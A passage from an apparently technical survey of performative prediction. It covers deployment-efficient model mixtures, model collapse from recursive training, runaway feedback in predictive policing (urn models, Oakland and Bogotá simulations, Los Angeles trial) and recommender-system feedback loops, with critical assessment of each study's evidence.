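A penalty handles feedback that is strong but smooth. The mixtures from the previous section, in which the engineer picks a model at random for each new case, also handle sudden jumps. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no single model is stable. If the engineer uses θ = 0.49 for half the cases and θ = 0.51 for the rest, half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and the average squared loss is 0.26. The best single prediction for those data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the engineer has almost nothing to gain by changing models. The choice of models still matters, because an equal mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 1 would be wrong every time.

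The method in Farina and Perdomo's earlier work can require very many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the largest gain still available from switching to a single model. The algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the space of possible models, and it ends with a mixture of about d·log(1/τ) models. It requires a convex loss but no assumption about how people respond. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when τ is small, no method can use many fewer deployments in the worst case.

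They had in mind platforms that collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The distributor retrains monthly, so it deploys even less often. With ten parameters and τ = 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, or nearly four years of retraining, not counting constants that the formula omits. If the response is weak enough for the 2020 theorem, the engineer can average the mixture's parameters into a single model, which is also stable.

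A mixture of models, like a single model, can be stable and still wrong about berries if every model in it withholds large berry orders. If one model submits such orders, the reviewer will judge some of them, and the engineer will learn from her verdicts.

### When the outside world also moves

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that come partly from people who respond to the model and partly from an outside source that does not. If the outside source supplies a share w of the data, the ratio that governs convergence is multiplied by 1 − w. For example, if half the data come from outside, a ratio of 1.5, which is too high for the original theorem, becomes 0.75.

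But the outside source may also change, and then the stable model changes with it. Lee and Zrnic give an upper bound on the extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model. The bound grows with the total distance the stable model moves. They tested this in a simulation based on credit records from 30,000 people. Some simulated applicants adjusted their features to improve their scores, while an outside group did not. When the outside group stayed the same, retraining did best if all the data came from that group. When the group's average features jumped at random every round, retraining did best if the group's share of the data shrank quickly. Data that the model doesn't affect can therefore steady retraining, but only if they don't change much themselves.

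### Influence makes learning harder

An employment agency might predict which job seekers will stay unemployed and offer training to those at highest risk. If the training works, many of them find jobs, and the agency's records no longer show what would have happened without the training. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on its training data. The limits rise with the share of training records that changed in response to predictions.

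Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the result with 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the model's loss on new people would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this limit, and the changed records accounted for the other 0.29. The guarantee is weak, since a forecast that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on this scale. They also simulated fully effective training for between 1 and 50 percent of job seekers, and the guarantee weakened as more people received the training.

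Predictions with a weaker guarantee aren't necessarily worse, because the limits allow for a worst case in which people in the sample act to fulfil the predictions and everyone else acts to defeat them. Hardt is more optimistic because he assumes a particular form of response, which lets him work out b from the changes between rounds. Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the original model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the later, altered records to estimate how strongly the wider population will respond.

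### Models trained on their own output

Language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and earlier models wrote some of the text they learn from. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and gradually loses rare content and variety. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of a model's outputs. A sample of 10,000 outputs will miss it 37 percent of the time. If the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its sample, a missed phrase drops out of the support, the set of outputs the model can generate, and only outside data can bring it back.

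Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that many early studies had replaced the old data in every generation. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories written by larger models, and generated a new dataset of the same size each round. Error on held-out stories rose when the new dataset replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when they added the new data to everything collected before. A growing dataset of purely generated stories still led to worse models, so size alone didn't explain the difference. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

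They also proved a version of the result for linear models. If new data replaces the old data each round, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates instead, round i adds an error of order 1/i², so the total error stays finite however many rounds are run.

Hardt treats real text as the stable signal and generated text as the feedback. If each training set is 10 percent real text and 90 percent output from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. If the engineer instead keeps all the old data and adds new text in the same proportions, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, because the old generated text dilutes the new real text. Keeping the old data protects against sampling error, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues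 found, but it slows the correction of errors already in the pool.

By this calculation, any fixed share of fresh real text is enough, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares appear insufficient and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studied models that generate data by gradually removing noise, found that the distribution remained stable when 90 percent of each round's data was fresh. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the sample size changes.

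Much of the disagreement probably comes from Hardt's assumption that every model fits its data perfectly. If each round of training instead adds a new error of size c, the total error can grow to ten times c with 10 percent real data (c/0.1), but it stays below 1.2 times c with 90 percent. Real data stabilize the loop in both cases, but the model trained with 10 percent real data may still be too inaccurate to use.

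A developer can collect new human text that includes phrases the model no longer generates, but the distributor gets no new verdicts on orders the proposer withholds.

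## When patrols decide which crimes are recorded

Police records can have gaps like those in the distributor's log. An officer who catches someone with drugs on a street corner would probably not have recorded the offence if she had patrolled elsewhere that evening. A burglary victim usually phones the police regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call the drug offence a discovered incident and the burglary a reported incident.

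Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Software that forecasts places ranks small areas by expected crime, and the department sends extra patrols to the highest-ranked areas. The crimes those patrols discover go into the records used for the next forecast. Crimes reported by the public go into the same records, but patrols affect those reports only if police presence changes how much crime occurs or how readily people call the police.

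### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac's simulation in *To predict and serve?* (2016) is the best-known early study of this loop. They compared police records with an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population with the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but in 2010 police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

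Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of crime forecasts, on the drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged the squares where police had already made many arrests. Patrols that followed it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at about the same rate.

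That disparity came from the old records, without any feedback. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent more crimes to each targeted square, as if the extra patrols had found them, and fed these into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other squares then grew wider than in a run without the added crimes. The 20 percent was an assumption, and no officers used these forecasts on patrol. Oakland's police turned the technology down, as Motherboard reported in *Minority Retort: Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing*.

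One objection was that people don't necessarily commit drug crimes where they live. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession, and that a home address is a reasonable proxy for where possession occurs. It added that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because the extra crimes patrols discover would distort even records that started out representative. That seems right, but the claim that patrols would be out of proportion to drug crime does depend on the estimates.

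### An urn with two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball, labelled A or B, for each recorded incident. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, the department adds another ball with the same label. The share of A balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that she goes to A the next day. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would equal its share of crime.

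The model assumes, favorably to the police, that an officer discovers crime at an area's true rate. Suppose that rate is 10 percent a day in both areas. If 70 percent of the balls are labeled A, the officer spends 70 percent of her days there and makes 70 percent of her discoveries there. The expected share of A balls stays at 70 percent, and any other starting share would also be expected to persist. This resembles the earlier example in which every model was stable because it produced data consistent with it.

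Chance still moves the share in the early days, but the share settles down as the urn fills up because each new ball matters less. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 609 A balls and 379 B balls, the final share of A balls averages 61.6 percent, with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. The department would keep sending roughly 62 percent of its patrols to A, even though the two areas were identical. If it had chosen the area by tossing a coin each day, the new records would have shown that the areas were equal.

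Now suppose the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. If y is the share of B balls, the chance that the next new ball says B is

11y / (11y + 10(1 − y)).

When y is 50 percent, the chance is 52.4 percent, which is the correct answer. But when y reaches 52.4 percent, the chance rises to 54.8 percent. The chance exceeds y at every value between 0 and 1, so the share of B balls tends to keep rising, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it converges to 100 percent. The records count B's extra crime twice, because each visit there finds more crime and because the officer visits B more often.

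The proof concerns the very long run. Ignoring chance, the number of B balls grows as the number of A balls to the power 1.1, so if the urn starts with 100 balls for each area, B reaches two-thirds of the total only when the urn holds about 300,000 balls. For areas this similar, a department's initial error would probably persist for years before any runaway growth became visible.

Forgetting old records makes the drift faster, because each new record then changes the share by more. It can also end patrols in an area. If the last ball for A disappears, the department never sends the officer there again, so it never adds another A ball. This violates common support, which Hardt's results on retraining require.

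### How far resident reports help

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's data. They took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379) and used the drug-use estimates to set their true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier area should therefore get 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent, of the patrols. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that drops old crimes from its data. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each.

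When updated only with discovered incidents, the urn model converged to sending every patrol to the busiest area. It did the same when the busiest area was paired with a randomly chosen one that had seven recorded incidents. In that pairing, the busiest area's correct share of patrols was 61.0 percent, but it began with 99 percent of the records.

Adding resident reports moves the urn closer to the true split of crime between the two areas, because reports arrive from both every day. Let w be the weight on reports, 1 − w the weight on discoveries, and x the busiest area's share of patrols. On average, each day adds 3.69 × (w + (1 − w)x) to the busiest area's count and 2.82 × (w + (1 − w)(1 − x)) to the other's. The urn settles where the busiest area's share of these additions equals x, which gives the following long-run shares.

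| Weight on resident reports | Long-run share of patrols for the busiest area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Giving even a small weight to residents' reports prevents runaway feedback, but only ignoring patrols' discoveries altogether removes the error. In the simulation that weighted the two equally, the urn still settled at the wrong share. These results assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

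### Correcting for where officers looked

The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries without adjusting for how often officers patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to its area. Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering an incident each day in either area, and she spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. She discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 percent of the A incidents and 10 percent of the B incidents leaves about nine of each, which correctly reflects the areas' equal discovery rates.

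To see why this works in general, let x be A's share of patrols, and let λ_A and λ_B be the discovery rates in A and B. The chance that a given day adds an A record is the chance of going to A, times the chance of a discovery, times the chance of keeping it, or x × λ_A × (1 − x). For B it is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The factor x(1 − x) cancels in the ratio of the two, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however patrols are divided, and the urn converges to the correct shares.

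The discard rule throws away 82 of the 100 discoveries in the example. The department could instead keep them all and weight each one by 1 divided by the probability that a patrol went to its area. The 90 incidents in A then count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100. This is inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper on surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. The discard rule is a random version of this method. It keeps A records with probability 1 − x and B records with probability x, which are the weights 1/x and 1/(1 − x) multiplied by x(1 − x). With three or more areas, the simple discard rule no longer corrects for where patrols go, but the weights still do.

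Either way, every area needs some patrols. If an area gets 1 percent of them, each discovery there counts as 100, so one chance arrest can distort the estimate. If it gets none, there are no discoveries to weight. The same limit applies to weighting a proposer's vetoes. A simulation in *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that it matters to look outside the favoured areas. Across 105 simulated versions of a predictive policing system, the average measure of unfair allocation between districts rose from 0.7 percent to 21.5 percent. The rate at which incidents came to light outside the predicted hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in unfairness, while the rate inside them explained about 5 percent. She and colleagues did not check the simulation against real patrols.

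In the Oakland simulations, the urn converged to the correct shares when the discard rule was applied. Ensign and colleagues also replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days of simulated incidents. Without the discard rule, its forecasts varied wildly between runs and settled at neither the correct share nor 100 percent. With the rule filtering its inputs, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct share but remained noisy. Complete runaway was therefore shown only for the urn, while the PredPol simulation supports only the weaker claim that feedback makes the forecasts unreliable.

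### Evidence from real patrols

Vendors have objected that these simulations use the wrong kind of record. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, note that PredPol says it uses no data on arrests or drug offences. The original makers of HunchLab, a competing product, say their crime data come from victims' reports. If so, the feedback loop from crimes that police discover themselves should be weak.

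*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a randomized trial of a system that used reported crimes. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013 and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and could patrol them between other duties. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

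The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on algorithm days (8.5 percent) than on analyst days (14.9 percent). Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol.

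The trial is evidence against an immediate racial effect of replacing the analyst with the algorithm. It can't show whether arrests were already biased under both, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. No division took part for more than eight months, and the two methods alternated by day in the same streets. Crimes recorded under one method would have been available to the other, so a slow distortion of the records could have affected both. The researchers also didn't measure whether patrols became more concentrated over time. They say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

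*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) looked more directly at how patrols change the records in an American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept generating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers saw with similar ones they never saw, while adjusting for each place's past crime.

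Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30 percent, with no sign that it had moved to nearby areas. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, although the evidence for this was weaker. Patrols can therefore lower or raise later forecasts. If they deter burglary, a patrolled area produces fewer burglary records and its next forecast falls, but if they lead to more traffic stops, the records and the forecast both rise. The urn model leaves out deterrence, so it describes only the traffic case. Jabri had no data on where officers went, but reports of gunfire rose in the boxes, which suggests that the forecasts changed police activity.

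Crime fell, but the policing may still have been unfair. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people in the targeted boxes, with no comparable fall among Black people.

### When residents report unevenly

If a department used only the incidents that people reported, crimes discovered on patrol would no longer feed back into its predictions, but its records would still depend on who calls the police. Akpinar and colleagues simulated this for Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of people who had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5 to 18 percent across districts, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported ones. Each day, the model picked the 50 grid squares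 with the highest predicted crime.

The district of Usaquén had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model gave it only 20.4 percent of its correct number of hot spots. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, got 126.1 percent of its correct number. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot. Because patrols in this simulation had no effect on the records, none of the error came from feedback.

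Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the model often picked the wrong squares within a district because a single rate cannot show where in the district crimes went unreported. A reliable correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. It warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

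This also makes the urn result less reassuring. Reports prevent runaway feedback in the urn, but they may pull patrols toward the wrong split. If two areas have equal crime, but residents report 13 percent of it in one and 28 percent in the other, an urn that uses only reports converges to sending 32 percent of patrols to the first area and 68 percent to the second.

### A comparison in Baltimore

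Many departments without predictive software use hot spots policing instead of random patrols, sending officers to places with a lot of recent crime. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with predictive policing, using real crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols with PredPol's algorithm and with two versions of hot spots policing, one using the past month of crimes and one using at least a year. They ran the simulations in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes themselves.

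PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But officers became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with one-month hot spots and in three with the longer version. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short term but might become worse in the long run. Replacing it with a map of last month's crimes would not remove the feedback loop.

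With PredPol, the racial gap in average police share widened in only half the settings. Where it narrowed, patrols had at first favoured neighbourhoods of one group and were shifting toward the other, so the gap might have widened again later. Changes in where residents reported crime could also draw patrols to a new area. The urn model has fixed crime rates and only two areas, so it cannot produce such reversals.

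The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the records covered. PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighbourhoods when the records covered only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighbourhoods in most settings when they covered all crimes. With the all-crimes records, mostly White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton got a larger share of officers than of crimes. Another city therefore can't use Lum and Isaac's finding for drug offences in Oakland to predict which neighbourhoods its own system would send more patrols to.

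However, Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes. If past policing had inflated the count in some Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would have understated over-policing there. They also gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent reporting rate, although Akpinar's survey data suggest that rates differ, and assumed that patrols deter no crime, although Jabri's results suggest that they do.

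### Police use in 2026

Motherboard reported that in a 2014 survey of American police departments, 38 percent of respondents said they already used predictive policing and 70 percent expected to adopt it within two to five years. A comparable recent figure is hard to find. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) still treats forecasting where crime will occur as a promising extension of hot spots policing, but describes the results as mixed and urges departments to confirm that their tools work.

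Police use of AI is growing, but much of the growth is in tasks other than forecasting where to patrol. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments using it to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage body-camera footage. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, December 2026) reports that many San Francisco Bay Area agencies were buying data-analysis programs from a company called Peregrine, which critics fear could increase racial profiling. Agencies that buy these programs do not necessarily use them to forecast where to patrol.

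Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If those units learn from the searches that follow, they will have data only on the drivers police stopped.

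## When recommendations shape the clicks that train the recommender

A recommender shows each user a few items, such as videos or products, from a catalogue too large to browse. It usually learns from what users click, watch or buy, and its picks affect what they have a chance to click on, much as patrols affect which drug offences officers have a chance to record. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates that recommending a title to the average user triples the chance that she watches it.

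Suppose a video site shows a user 90 cooking videos and 10 jazz videos in a month, and she clicks on 30 percent of each. The log then contains 27 cooking clicks and 3 jazz clicks. An engineer who looks only at the clicks would conclude that she much prefers cooking, although she likes both equally. The engineer can correct this exposure effect by dividing clicks by showings, provided the site recorded what it showed.

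Exposure may also change what she likes. If a month of cooking videos gets her interested in cooking, she may click on 40 percent of them the next month. Dividing clicks by showings doesn't remove this effect, because 40 percent is now her true rate. The site can't tell from the log whether she would have become interested anyway. To find out, it would have to show similar users different amounts of cooking videos and compare them later.

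### Testing a new recommender on an old log

Engineers often test a new recommender on logged clicks before they launch it. They hide part of the log and check whether the new model ranks the hidden items near the top of each user's list. If the old model never showed a user some video, she probably never clicked on it, so a new model gets no credit for ranking it first, even if she would have loved it. A new model that resembles the old one tends to score better because more of its top picks are in the log. A new proposer that resembled the old one would have the same advantage when tested on old verdicts, since withheld orders have no verdicts.

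Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, tested two models on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Higher scores mean better rankings.

| Films in the test | Share of test ratings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 most-rated films | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| The other 3,445 films | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
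| All films together | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |

Model B was better on 99 percent of the ratings, but four films put model A ahead overall. Whether it is a mistake to rank model A first depends on why those films had so many ratings. Jadidinejad and colleagues used the number of ratings a film received to estimate how often the site had shown it, so they could not distinguish films the site promoted from films people sought out.

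Stronger evidence comes from two datasets, one of songs and one of coats, in which users also rated randomly chosen items. The researchers ranked 104 versions of various models twice, once by the usual test and once by the ratings of random items. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at 0.62 for songs and 0.20 for coats. Ignoring ties, they agreed on which model was better in about 81 percent of pairs for songs and 60 percent for coats, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, especially for coats, where there were only 290 users. Scoring often-shown and rarely shown items separately, then weighting each score by its share of the ratings, raised the agreement to 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats.

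### Repeated retraining with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an early simulation that isolated the exposure effect by keeping users' tastes fixed. Each of 100 users chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. Users chose based on their own partly accurate idea of what they would like and on how high the recommender ranked each item. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, while in the other it started after ten rounds and retrained every round.

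The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared this with the ideal, the similarity that resulted when recommendations matched users' true tastes. After a single training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, every algorithm except random recommendation made their choices more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility, the benefit users got from their choices.

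Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to make choices too similar to those of their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues conclude that homogenization leads some users to make worse choices, and they suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most. But the evidence is a correlation, and an algorithm might serve people with unusual tastes badly for other reasons. Retraining was also not the only difference between the two versions, which collected different amounts of data before the first recommendation.

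In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' environment to make a more direct comparison. One copy of an algorithm learned from ratings of the items it recommended, and another learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. The copy trained on random items made users' recommendations more alike than the other copy did, the opposite of what we would expect if feedback caused homogenization. In a second environment, built from MovieLens ratings, feedback did make recommendations more alike.

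Krauth and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. For example, an algorithm that describes each user with only a few numbers may treat different people alike whatever data it receives. Growing similarity on a platform is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop. The result doesn't directly contradict Chaney and colleagues, who measured the similarity of users' choices rather than of the recommendations users received.

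Feedback can make predictions less accurate even when it doesn't homogenize recommendations. In both environments, the algorithm predicted ratings more accurately when Krauth and colleagues reweighted its data to correct for what it had chosen to recommend. Their correction extends the weighting used for police patrols to systems that never recommend the same item to a user twice. It still requires every item to have had some chance of being recommended to every user at some point.

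### When exposure changes tastes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied the other effect, in which tastes move with exposure. Let μ_t(a), a real number, be a user's interest in item a at time t. The distance between the user's current and original interests is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items. The system is strongly degenerate if this distance is certain to tend to infinity. It is weakly degenerate if the distance is certain to exceed any given bound at some time, even if it later shrinks again.

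In the simulation, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in the item. A click raises her interest by a step δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. If δ is 0.01 and her interest is 0.5, she clicks 62 percent of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.0024 per showing. At an interest of 2, she clicks 88 percent of the time and the average rise is 0.0076. On average, interest therefore grows faster the further it is above zero, and falls faster the further it is below.

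If δ is negative, a click lowers a user's interest, as when someone tires of a topic, and her interest keeps returning to about zero. This case is still weakly degenerate, because over unlimited time an improbable run of responses will eventually push her interest past any limit. The weak definition therefore includes tastes that are stable in practice. Only the strong definition matches the usual worry that recommendations drive people to extremes.

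An accurate model can speed up degeneration. If a recommender has an exact model of a user's interests and always shows her the five items she likes most, she will click on many of them, and her interest in them will rise. In simulations with 100 items, this recommender changed interests faster than two standard algorithms that learned interests from clicks and tried items whose appeal was uncertain. Random recommendations changed interests most slowly.

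Jiang and colleagues propose slowing degeneration with continuous random exploration and a growing pool of items. But adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender sped up degeneration, because the recommender sometimes found items in which interest grew faster than in the original favourites. More noise slowed degeneration. Even fully random recommendations eventually cause degeneration if the pool is fixed, since the system must show at least one item infinitely many times.

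If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. But new items help only if the system shows them. Even with a pool that grew this fast, the perfectly informed recommender caused degeneration because it kept showing old favourites. Random recommendations stopped causing degeneration even when the pool grew more slowly.

This early work shows how such a loop could operate, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the rule for how interests change and simulated one user at a time. They note that a real platform cannot observe interests directly and would need a good proxy.

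### Simulations with shopping and music data

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the real Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories. It simulates two more years of purchases and retrains the recommender every month. The adoption rate is the chance that a user chooses from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of following a separate rule for her own choices, and the study varies it from 0 to 1.

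They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a few. The table gives the changes between no adoption and full adoption for the two algorithms that differed most.

| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of an average user's purchases | Down 11% | Down 35% |
| Variety of all users' purchases together | Down 28% | About the same |
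| Similarity between users | Up 110% | Down 33% |

With most of the algorithms, individuals spread their purchases more evenly while total demand became more concentrated. Both can happen if a recommender leads people with different habits to add the same bestsellers to their purchases. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, which was also the most accurate in initial tests, largely avoided this concentration.

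A lower individual Gini coefficient doesn't necessarily mean someone tries more things. The researchers calculated it only over items the person had already bought, so buying two products ten times each gives the same score, 0, as buying twenty products once each.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation to eight algorithms and added listening data from the music service Last.fm. Individual variety after the two years was again often higher with more adoption, strongly for music but only slightly for shopping. The effect on collective demand depended more on the setting. With an algorithm called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while on Last.fm it changed little with any algorithm. SpectralCF also made individual listening on Last.fm more even, but mostly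 by spreading plays differently across music people already listened to.

The later study also found that, within each simulation, individual variety fell over the two years with every algorithm at any fixed adoption rate. Users started with more variety when adoption was higher, but it still declined. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

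That conclusion seems too strong. They report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The rule for users' own choices may explain much of it, since it draws 40 percent of the options from a user's past favourites and another 40 percent from items popular with everyone. The evidence from Amazon that recommendations concentrate total demand is stronger, because that concentration changed with the adoption rate.

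### Experiments on real platforms

Viewing on Netflix became less concentrated as recommendations improved. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on niche titles. The researchers, all Netflix employees, argue that weaker algorithms recommend hits when they have little data about other titles, and that better algorithms need less data to find a good match.

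This counts against a general claim that better recommenders concentrate demand. It doesn't contradict the Amazon simulations, which compared recommendations with no recommendations rather than a newer system with an older one.

An experiment on a short-video platform gives more direct evidence about missing exposure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. For a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

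Luo and colleagues explain this as the recommender correcting an earlier mistake. It had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so they produced few clicks that could have changed the estimate. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos.

Because the platform chose the users at random, the experiment is good evidence that the campaign raised usage, but weaker evidence of why the increase lasted. The recommender may have detected an interest that users already had, or the campaign may have created a new one. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with changes in the recommended content and differences between users who had previously seen more or less of it.

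Neither experiment varied retraining alone, so claims about the effects of many rounds of retraining still rest largely on simulation. A direct test would need separate copies of a recommender, some learning only from their own users' clicks and others from clicks on randomly chosen items. Showing users random items could lower engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that fully random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16 percent, with hardly any gain in overall variety, although randomizing a small share of recommendations should reduce engagement much less.

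## When a successful warning removes the outcome it predicted

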